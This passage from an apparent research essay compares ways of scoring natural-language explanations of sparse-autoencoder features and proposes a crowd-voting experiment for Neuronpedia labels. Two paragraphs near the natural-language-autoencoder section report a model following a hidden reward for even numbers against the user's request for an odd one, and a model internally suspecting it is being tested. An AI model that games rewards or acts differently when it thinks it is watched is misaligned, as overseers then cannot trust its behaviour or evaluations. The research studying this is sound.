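*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* grades evidence by the claim it supports. It counts selected activating examples, the main evidence that Neuronpedia's players had, as weak evidence for a description of when a feature is active. Correct predictions on new texts are stronger evidence, and predictions that also hold for near misses and counterexamples are stronger still, though neither requires an intervention. The paper counts a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence for a claim about the feature's role in the model until researchers have ruled out reconstruction error and tested for other pathways.

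The label "war" could make any of three claims:

| Claim | Suitable test | Why a true claim might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is active on texts about war | New texts about war, near misses and unrelated texts | The test sentences are poor examples |
| Raising the feature makes the model write about war | Steering at several strengths and on several prompts, with many random directions for comparison | The prompts or strengths don't suit the feature |
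| The model normally uses the feature when it writes about war | Ablation and swaps on ordinary text, with the SAE's error left in place | Other features make up for the change |

A successful steering test supports the second claim but doesn't establish the third. Liu and Chen make the same distinction, noting that an abnormal pathway may be acceptable if the claim is only that an edit can control the output. If steering fails at every reasonable strength, and on prompts where the feature is naturally active, that is good evidence against the second claim, however many people voted for the label. It is little evidence for or against the first. Since most labels on Neuronpedia come from activating texts and don't mention effects, it is usually fairest to read them as descriptions of inputs and judge them by how well they predict activations on new text.

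## Whether automatic scores avoid the problem

A language model can check how well labels predict features' behavior on new text for millions of features, too many for any crowd to check. Sounding right doesn't raise a label's score in such a check, but an inaccurate label can still score well, depending on which texts the researchers choose and what they count as success.

### The simulation score

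Bills and colleagues introduced the simulation score, which Neuronpedia's game later used. GPT-4 first reads passages marked with a neuron's activity and writes an explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then receives only this explanation and some passages, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The score is

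correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly as the neuron does, and a useless explanation scores about 0.

Automatic scores depend heavily on the choice of passages. EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose researchers score explanations on ten of its top passages, each 64 tokens long, five with "don't stop" and five with "won't stop". The correct explanation scores 1, but so does "the word 'stop'", because every "stop" in the sample activates the feature. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" misses half of the activations and scores about 0.70.

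Researchers often add random passages, but these rarely include a near miss such as "the bus stop". Simulation scores can therefore be biased towards broad labels, as votes may be when voters see only top examples. This may partly explain why precision averaged only 0.64 for the high-scoring explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

Bills and colleagues warn that a high-scoring explanation may do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it only describes a correlation. The score also doesn't measure the neuron's effects. They point out that a neuron active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or could be counting sentences. The explanation "active on full stops" would get the same score in both cases.

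An explanation can also score badly even when there is evidence for it. One Neuronpedia user found that typing a line break easily produced high activation, but the explanation based on it still got a low score. The line break may have been only part of the pattern, or GPT-4 may have been bad at predicting activity from that description.

### Picking out the activating texts

EleutherAI's cheaper tests check whether a language model can use an explanation to classify text. In *detection*, the model uses the explanation to pick out which passages in a mixed set should activate the feature. The activating passages span all levels of activation, so an explanation that fits only the strongest examples scores lower. In *fuzzing*, the model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. An explanation that names the right topic but the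 wrong words could pass detection and fail fuzzing.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Method | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
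| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Detection with Llama costs about 0.6 cents per feature, while Lin paid 24 cents for each simulation score. Comparing numerical summaries of the explanation and the passages costs even less, about 0.05 cents per feature.

To compare the scores with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages, on a scale from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, but only 0.32 with the cheapest method. With 81 explanations, the differences between the first three could easily be due to chance.

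The agreement between automatic scores and human raters suggests that the scores measure something sensible, but it doesn't show that they are free of human mistakes. The raters judged whether an explanation fitted a passage, and an explanation that is too broad fits every passage that activates the feature. A score could therefore match their judgments perfectly and still fail to detect that an explanation is too broad. The comparison also covers explanations of different features, not competing explanations of the same feature.

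Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. A year later, EleutherAI reported that language models' explanations were similar to human ones, but its human explanations all came from one researcher, who explained 35 features. EleutherAI adds that people don't always write explanations with these tests in mind, and that the explanations people find good might need a different measure.

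Detection includes inactive passages, so in principle it can catch a label that is too broad. EleutherAI concedes that randomly chosen passages are a weak check, especially for rare features. It experimented with taking counterexamples from similar features, which should supply more near misses, but had not yet dealt properly with cases where both features were active. In its early version of fuzzing, the language model also failed badly at spotting wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens.

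Another EleutherAI test reverses the task by having a language model write new texts from the explanation and counting how many activate the feature. Given the explanation "the word 'stop'", the model might write "the bus stop". If that text doesn't activate the feature, the label is too broad. The test would miss a label that is too narrow, because every text written from "'stop' after 'don't'" could activate the feature even if "stop" also activates it in other contexts. A significant fraction of the explanations that EleutherAI tested failed to produce activating sentences.

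### Scoring a feature's effect

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words to do with reputation but has no simple pattern in its activating texts. For such cases they devised an *intervention score*. The model under study continues some prompts normally and again with the feature raised. A second language model then measures how probable the explanation seems after each text:

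score = average of [log P(explanation | steered text) − log P(explanation | normal text)]

If the explanation is a hundred times as probable after a steered text as after a normal one, that pair contributes log 100, or about 4.6. A familiar phrase is more probable than an odd one after either text, so subtracting one log probability from the other should remove most of the advantage of sounding natural. A strong enough intervention could make any feature's effect obvious, so the researchers compare features only when the interventions change the model's predictions by the same amount.

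Explanations of real SAE features scored higher on this test than explanations assigned at random. Across features in one layer, intervention scores for explanations written from a feature's effects had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores for explanations written from its activating texts. This suggests that some features which look meaningless from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe, and a site that ranked explanations by fuzzing alone would make those features look inexplicable. Because the two scores applied to different explanations, the correlation doesn't mean that an accurate description of a feature's inputs tends to be wrong about its effects.

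### Training an explainer on activations

The methods above score explanations that are already written. *SAEExplainer* uses scores to train the model that writes them. This model receives the feature's vector directly and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations. It then writes six candidates for each feature. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of the four produces. The explainer learns to prefer the top-scoring candidate over one that scored clearly lower. Developers often train chatbots in much the same way on people's preferences between two answers, but here the preferences come from the feature's activations.

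This training discourages vague labels. Neuronpedia described one feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written from that description did not activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's description named the programming language Dart, and the resulting text activated the feature more strongly than any example in Neuronpedia's records.

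In the human test, three annotators used explanations instead of rating them. Each read explanations of 50 features and chose which of two texts activated each feature. The wrong text was similar in meaning but did not activate the feature, so an explanation that was too broad could fit both.

| Source of explanation | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |
| Claude | 40.67 |
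| GPT | 37.33 |
| Activation Oracles (another trained explainer) | 31.67 |
| Neuronpedia's standard explanations | 31.00 |

Guessing would give a score of 25. If annotators either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it for about 75% of features with SAEExplainer and 24% with Neuronpedia's standard explanations. With 50 features, that gap is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain SAEExplainer's three-point lead over Claude.

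The training reward also has weaknesses. It counts only the best of four texts, so a partly wrong explanation can get the full score. For example, the label "2000 and 2001" is partly wrong for the feature that responds to "2000" but not "2001". If each text mentions one of the two years at random, the chance that at least one mentions "2000" is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. A label that is too narrow can also score well, since four sentences about one strong trigger are enough.

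*SAEExplainer* reports a related trade-off. Increasing the number of candidates from two to six and then ten made the explanations better at producing activating texts but worse at describing the feature's effect on output. The researchers suggest that choosing the highest activation from a larger pool favours specific trigger words over the feature's wider meaning. They tested this on only one layer. If it holds more generally, this scoring method would avoid voters' preference for familiar themes but introduce a bias towards narrow triggers.

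### Rebuilding activity from text

*Natural language autoencoders* use no activating examples and no list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work together. The first turns the original model's whole vector for one token into a few short paragraphs. The second reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher the reward for the text. The researchers report success as

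1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

which is 1 for perfect rebuilding and 0 for no improvement on the mean. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. The text is readable because, at the start of training, Claude reads passages and guesses what a language model would be thinking at the end of each, and the first copy learns to write the same way. A penalty then discourages the copy from drifting too far. Plausibility therefore enters before any scoring, through guesses by a model that has never seen the vector.

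Many of the resulting claims are false. On a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 named a source that the passage didn't mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the MATS research programme, 64% of this autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens and confirming them by other methods.

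In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld object that a text can identify an internal state without correctly describing what the state does. They imagine an explanation that lists words the state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The second copy may need only the list of words to rebuild the vector. The claim about breaking bad news could then be true, false or missing without much effect on the reward.

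Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that a claim's truth affects rebuilding. When they deleted single claims from explanations, deleting a true claim hurt rebuilding more on average than deleting a false one. But false claims related to the passage also helped more than unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that they would expect this pattern if the reward depended on closeness to the right topic and true claims were usually the closest. The deletions also covered only claims about the passage, not about what the model was doing with it.

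The MATS project tested the objection more directly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It trained one autoencoder from Claude's normal guesses and another from Claude's deliberately false statements. After training, they scored 0.70 and 0.68 on rebuilding, although only 7.6% of the first's claims and 0.7% of the second's were true of the text. Claude usually quoted the passage's last word correctly even in its false statements, and that word may have carried most of the useful information. An autoencoder trained to describe only the end of the passage scored 0.67.

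The reward did remove merely useless material. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting explanation, it disappeared within the first 12% of training. The sentence used up some of the limited space and was the same every time, so it couldn't help distinguish one vector from another. A false statement can survive if it varies with the passage, because it can then help distinguish vectors.

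### Checking the autoencoder's claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat successful rebuilding as proof, and they tested several explanations by other means. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that the model was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the explanation's rabbit references to mouse ones, rebuilt vectors from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time it used the rhyme the researchers intended.

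Steering towards "mouse" might simply make the word more likely, so another test is more informative. Opus was asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit didn't name a number to promote. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but argue that the state could represent the instructions rather than a belief about what earns a reward. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers note that it doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

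In other cases the explanation led to evidence outside the model. An early version of Opus sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and explanations of its internals kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. An explanation can be useful in this way even if many of its details are false.

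The dispute is hardest to settle for claims that a model privately suspects it is being tested. The autoencoder's reports mentioned this suspicion more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing also changed the reports as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial wording or the format of a test would respond the same way. The experiments are good evidence that the reports track something about being tested, but they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

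Šekrst and Geld propose using interventions to test a sample of claims about what states do, and reporting those claims separately from the words that only identify the state. They would also publish the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

### What each method rewards

| Method | What earns a high score | Errors it can miss |
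|---|---|---|
| Votes based on activating examples | Convincing people who have seen the examples | Labels that are too broad, wrong claims about effects |
| Simulation, detection and fuzzing | Helping a language model predict activity on chosen texts | Labels that are too broad when the texts include no near misses, wrong claims about effects |
| SAEExplainer's training reward | Leading a language model to write at least one strongly activating text | Labels that are too narrow or partly wrong, wrong claims about effects |
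| Intervention score | Matching what the model writes when the feature is raised | Wrong claims about inputs |
| Reconstruction | Holding enough information to rebuild a vector | False details, wrong claims about what a state does |

Automatic scores remove the direct reward for convincing people, but the candidate explanations can still favor plausibility. A score can only rank the candidates available, and language models tend to write the kind of label that people would. How much this matters depends on whether the score tests what the explanation claims. SAEExplainer began by imitating Neuronpedia's labels, and feedback from the features' activity made its explanations much more useful to the annotators. In the MATS experiment, rewarding reconstruction raised the share of true claims only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the autoencoder that began with false claims, and the share fell from 21% to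 7.6% in the one that began with Claude's honest guesses.

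## An experiment to decide the question, and better ways to rank

Before anyone votes, researchers can use automatic scores and interventions to establish which of several explanations is most accurate. They could then hold the vote and see which one wins. The experiment proposed below does this, though a pilot would have to check its sizes and thresholds.

### Four labels for each feature

The researchers would write four labels for each of 200 SAE features. Two would be accurate and two inaccurate, and each pair would have one fluent label and one awkward one.

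*SAEExplainer* describes a feature that would suit the test. The feature is active on the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 had described it as active on third-person verbs ending in "-s", which is neat and fits "Hates" perfectly well. But a sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends" didn't activate the feature at all, while a list of titles such as "The Dog Hates Mondays" produced over four times the highest activation in Neuronpedia's records. SAEExplainer's own label was accurate but rambling, so a vote might well have gone to GPT-5's. The four labels could be:

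| | Fluent | Awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The word "Hates" in film titles | In film titles, "Hates" the word |
| Inaccurate | Third-person verbs that end in -s | In -s ending, verbs of third-person |

All four labels have six words, because voters may notice a longer one. To check that the awkward wording hasn't changed the meaning, the researchers would give the two versions to separate groups of readers and have both groups sort the same 50 texts into those that fit the label and those that don't. They would rewrite any pair for which the groups disagreed about more than two texts. Other readers, who had seen no examples, would rate how convincing each label sounded. The gap in ratings between fluent and awkward labels should be about the same for accurate labels as for inaccurate ones.

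The experiment could choose its features with the filter from *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), in which a language model rejects a feature if the words that activate it most have unrelated meanings, even when the surrounding passages are on similar topics. Without such a filter, some features in the experiment would have no short accurate label, but the filter would also exclude neurons like the one for Berlin's towns and the letter c.

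### Fixing faithfulness before the vote

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a suitable test for labels that describe inputs. Two language models wrote descriptions using one set of articles, and each tested the other's descriptions on a second set. For each feature, the researchers collected up to 50 activating texts from all levels of activation, 50 random inactive texts, and up to 50 harder inactive texts, on which a feature with a similar direction was active. The score is the probability that the testing model rates a random activating text above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1.

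In the proposed experiment, a label would count as accurate if it scored at least 0.9 against the harder texts, and inaccurate if it scored less than 0.7. The researchers would publish every score before voting began, so nobody could reclassify a label after seeing whether it won.

Some labels would describe effects, and the steering test would determine whether those labels are accurate. The effect should also be specific. In a toy model, Bal compared the change in the output a feature was supposed to control with the average change in all other outputs. Similarly, "makes the model write about war" should count as accurate only if steering increases words about war much more than it increases other words.

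Voters can't reject a label if nothing on the page counts against it, so the experiment needs different kinds of inaccurate label. For 100 features, the inaccurate labels would not fit several of the strongest examples, so a careful voter could always catch them. For 50, they would be too broad, like the one about verbs, and only near misses would expose them. For the last 50, they would state the effect a reader might guess from the activating texts, and only steered text would expose them. If accurate labels won in the first group but not in the others, the cause would be the evidence voters saw, not their taste.

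### Voters and worlds

The researchers would assign each voter at random to one of four arms. Half the voters would see how many earlier voters had chosen each label, and half wouldn't. Within each half, some would see twelve strongly activating texts, and the rest would see six of those, three near misses and three steered texts, so everyone would have about the same amount to read. The researchers would pick the near misses by a fixed rule, so that they couldn't choose ones that gave away the answer. The labels would appear in a new random order for each voter.

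Each arm with visible counts would have eight parallel worlds, like Music Lab's, and each world would collect 50 votes on every feature. If each person voted on 20 features, a world would need 500 people and the 16 worlds 8,000. The two arms without counts would have 1,000 people each. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, explain why each of these arms should be twice the size of a world: researchers can split it at random into two halves and compare them as if they were two worlds. Repeating the split a thousand times shows how much disagreement to expect from chance alone.

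In total, 10,000 people would cast 200,000 votes. If each vote takes a minute and voters earn $12 an hour, the voting would cost about $48,000, including a 20% platform fee.

Eight worlds may be too few to detect small differences. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, ran four worlds for each of four ways of presenting ten science stories. They calculated that they would have needed 16 worlds per method to confirm one of the small differences they saw, and 50 to confirm another. Running two hundred contests in each world should help, since each of their worlds had only one.

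The experiment would answer the question by measuring how much accuracy and fluency each raise a label's chance of winning, and how often two worlds have different winners for the same feature. If one label wins in six of the eight worlds and another wins in the other two, 12 of the 28 pairs of worlds have different winners. Voters in the same world influence one another, so the margins of error should come from comparing worlds, not individual voters.

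### What each view predicts

The three views expect different results:

| Arm | Votes favour the better story | A crowd's errors cancel | Votes propose and tests decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts hidden, strong examples only | Fluent inaccurate labels beat awkward accurate ones, even when the examples expose the error | Accurate labels win when the examples expose the error, and about half the time otherwise | Many winners are inaccurate, but the top two usually include an accurate label |
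| Counts hidden, all the evidence | Accurate labels win hardly any more often | Accurate labels win nearly every contest | Accurate labels win more often, but tests still overturn some winners |
| Counts visible, strong examples only | Fluent labels still win, though worlds disagree about which | Accurate labels win less often than with counts hidden | The top two are a less useful shortlist |
| Counts visible, all the evidence | Fluent labels win in most worlds | Accurate labels usually win, but less often than with counts hidden | Shortlists are good in most worlds, but single winners are unreliable |

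Voting is useful for choosing which labels to test only if the top two include an accurate label more often than chance. Two labels drawn at random from the four, of which two are accurate, would include at least one accurate label 83% of the time. If the winner was almost always accurate, there would be little need to test it.

### Reading a set of invented results

Suppose the experiment produced these figures, which are made up:

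| Arm | Accurate label wins, strong examples expose the error | Accurate label wins, they don't | Fluent label wins | Pairs of worlds (or halves) with different winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts hidden, strong examples only | 81% | 46% | 84% | 12% |
| Counts hidden, all the evidence | 86% | 74% | 76% | 11% |
| Counts visible, strong examples only | 74% | 47% | 75% | 34% |
| Counts visible, all the evidence | 79% | 67% | 69% | 31% |

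The 81% would rule out the idea that voters ignore accuracy. With 100 features, the 46% is close enough to half to be chance, so voters who had no evidence against the inaccurate labels would have been guessing between the two meanings. Adding near misses and steered text raises the 46% to 74%, a much larger change than hiding the counts produces. When counts are visible, accurate labels and fluent labels both win less often and the worlds disagree more, which would suggest that herding mostly makes the results more random.

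Voters would still have a strong taste for fluent wording. To measure it, the researchers could fit the individual votes to

share of votes for label i = exp(a × Pᵢ + b × Fᵢ) / (the same expression summed over all four labels)

where P is 1 for a fluent label and 0 for an awkward one, and F is 1 for an accurate label and 0 for an inaccurate one. Say that in the first arm, when the examples expose the error, the fluent accurate label gets 48% of votes, the awkward accurate one 16%, the fluent inaccurate one 27% and the awkward inaccurate one 9%. Fluency triples a label's votes, so a = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Accuracy multiplies them by 48/27, so b ≈ 0.58. Between an awkward truth and a fluent mistake, 63% of voters would choose the mistake.

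In the selection model, voting does worse than a random draw if the correlation between plausibility and faithfulness is below −b/a, which here seems to be −0.52. But a and b depend on how awkward and how inaccurate the researchers made the labels. If the fluent and awkward labels differed in plausibility by two of the standard deviations found among ordinary labels, and the accurate and inaccurate ones differed in faithfulness by only one, a and b would be 0.55 and 0.58 per standard deviation, and the threshold would be −1.05. No correlation can be below −1, so voting on these features could never do worse than a random draw. When the page doesn't reveal the error, b is about zero, and any negative correlation would make voting worse than a random draw.

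The experiment can't measure the correlation between plausibility and faithfulness, because its design makes fluent labels accurate and inaccurate equally often. To find that correlation, the researchers would need to collect perhaps ten naturally written labels for each feature, from both people and language models, and measure each label's plausibility and faithfulness. They should include features that failed the filter, because an accurate label for a feature with two unrelated meanings is bound to be clumsy.

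Paid voters may also differ from the people who use Neuronpedia. Salganik and Watts repeated Music Lab with 2,930 people who were older and more international than the original teenagers. Visible counts again made success more unequal and less predictable, but different songs did well, and the songs' average ranks in the two experiments had a correlation of only 0.52. Repeating the experiment with interpretability researchers might show a similar amount of herding but quite different winning explanations.

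### Hiding the counts and shuffling the order

A site can improve its rankings without waiting for the experiment, most simply by hiding vote counts from each person until they have voted. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020), Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues had nearly 1,200 online workers choose between two randomly ordered answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. When the page showed no information about popularity, people chose the first answer 52% of the time. When the page falsely labeled the first answer as the most popular, they chose it 59% of the time.

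The researchers explain these choices with a simple model. A person guesses at random with probability r. Otherwise, they take the first answer with probability p, and if they don't, they pick the answer closer to their own estimate. If a site puts the answer with the most votes first, people who automatically take the first answer have the same effect as those who follow the leader in the earlier copying model. With the popularity message, p was 0.21, so the better answer is sure to reach the top eventually only if more than 63% of people would prefer it on its merits. Without the message, p was 0.05, and the threshold falls to 53%. In simulations of closer contests, a worse answer could still be in first place after 20,000 votes.

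Hiding the counts has drawbacks. People guessed more without the popularity message, with r estimated at 0.28, compared with 0.08 with the message. Even so, the total share of choices unrelated to quality was lower without it, at about 18% compared with 23%. Random guesses do less harm than following the leader because they cancel out, but that takes more votes. Visitors who only want to know which label is best would also have to vote before seeing the counts, or not see them at all.

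Shuffling the order for each visitor removes the advantage of first place and costs nothing to run, but it can put a poor label at the top. A site could shuffle only the labels that have few votes, as Burghardt and colleagues suggest. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* describes a 45-day trial of a similar idea on a site with 1,000 jokes and quotations. The site left its 20 most popular items in place, shuffled the items that nobody had yet seen, and inserted them below the top 20. Few features have 20 labels, so Neuronpedia would have to start shuffling much higher in the list.

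It is also possible to correct the votes afterwards. If a label gets 55% of votes while it is first and marked as the most popular, the model's estimate of its support on merit is

((0.55 − r/2) / (1 − r) − p) / (1 − p) = ((0.55 − 0.04) / 0.92 − 0.21) / 0.79 ≈ 0.44

so the other label is probably the one people prefer. In simulations this correction often beat ranking by popularity after 20 to 50 votes, though few neurons in the early Neuronpedia game had that many. It also covers only two options, and a site would have to estimate p and r for its own visitors.

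A site can also rank items by the share of viewers who choose them, instead of by total votes. Abeliuk and colleagues tried this with 1,621 people. When they sorted stories by popularity, a different story won in each of the four worlds, and low-quality stories won in two of them. When they sorted by the share of readers who recommended each story, while still displaying its popularity, the same two good stories took first place in all four worlds. But they calculated those shares from all 16 worlds, and a real site has only one. The method would also help less with short labels, which people can read at a glance. It corrects for how many people looked at a label, but it still measures appeal.

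### Merging duplicates

To illustrate Lin's worry about "banana" and "bananas", suppose a feature is active on bananas, and 60 of 100 voters recognize this while 40 think it is active on cherries.

| Label | Votes | Votes after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 33 | 60 |
| Bananas | 27 | |
| Cherry | 40 | 40 |

"Cherry" wins although most voters reject it. Letting people choose several labels would also solve this, provided the 60 chose both versions.

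Ranked voting is less dependable. In instant-runoff voting, the label with the fewest first choices drops out and its votes pass to each voter's next choice. With the votes above, "bananas" drops out and "banana" wins by 60 to 40. But suppose the first choices are 28 for "banana", 32 for "bananas" and 40 for "cherry". Suppose also that 11 of the 28 "banana" voters rank "bananas" last because they have noticed that the plural never activates the feature. "Banana" drops out, 17 of its votes go to "bananas" and 11 to "cherry", and "cherry" wins by 51 to 49. If nobody had submitted "bananas", "banana" would have won by 60 to 40.

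Some voting rules guarantee that a duplicate won't change the result, but only if every voter ranks the two versions next to each other. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that this guarantee generally fails for near-duplicates. In real elections and other datasets, though, instant-runoff voting often gave the same result with or without the near-duplicate. This was more likely the more alike the two options were.

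Merging similar labels avoids the problem but can lose information. Lin feared that a loose similarity check would discard excellent explanations that looked almost the same as existing ones but scored very differently. For example, "2000" and "2000 and 2001" are similar, but only one may be right. A safer check would have a language model use each label to predict activations on near-miss texts, and the site would merge two labels only if the predictions matched. The site would have to find suitable texts for each feature before it could merge that feature's labels.

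### Asking for predictions

A larger change would be to have people mark which texts fit a label, as in the crowd method of Oikarinen and colleagues, instead of asking them which label they like.

Some evidence suggests that the resulting scores are useful. *Beyond Top Activations* used explanations to search for neurons that could recognise kinds of object the model hadn't been trained to name. The explanation method with the best crowd scores also found the best neurons. On a set of ten classes, a neuron chosen using its explanations rated a picture of the right class above a picture of another class 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a neuron chosen using one of the lower-scoring methods.

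The main drawback is cost. At *Beyond Top Activations*'s rate of $2.16 per explanation, scoring the experiment's 800 labels would cost $1,728, but Neuronpedia's 50 million would cost $108 million. That rate was for images, and text would probably cost more because it takes longer to read. Automatic detection with an open model would cost about $300,000 for all 50 million. The researchers advise using only automatic scores if a project can afford fewer than about 100 human ratings per explanation, combining the two between 100 and about 1,000, and using only human ratings above 1,000. It would therefore make sense to save human ratings for labels that someone intends to rely on. Marking texts is also duller than choosing a favourite, so a site that depends on volunteers might lose many of them.

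### Separate labels for inputs and outputs

Marking which texts fit a label tests the label only as a description of the feature's inputs. A feature page could have two fields, one for the texts that activate the feature and one for what the model writes when the feature is raised. People would then not have to choose between "competition in business and finance" and "war" for the feature that responds to one and promotes the other. Each field would be judged on its own evidence, so steered text would not count as evidence in the first.

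Accuracy in one field is little guarantee of accuracy in the other. *SAEExplainer* tested its labels at five depths in Gemma 2 9B. Over 80% of labels passed the input test at both 70% and 90% of the way through the model, but the share that passed the output test fell between those two depths and was lowest at 90%.

Two fields would split the same number of votes across twice as many contests. The site would also have to generate steered text for every feature at several strengths. Many features have no effect that a short phrase could describe, so the second field would need a "no clear effect" option. Otherwise, voters would pick the best-sounding guess.
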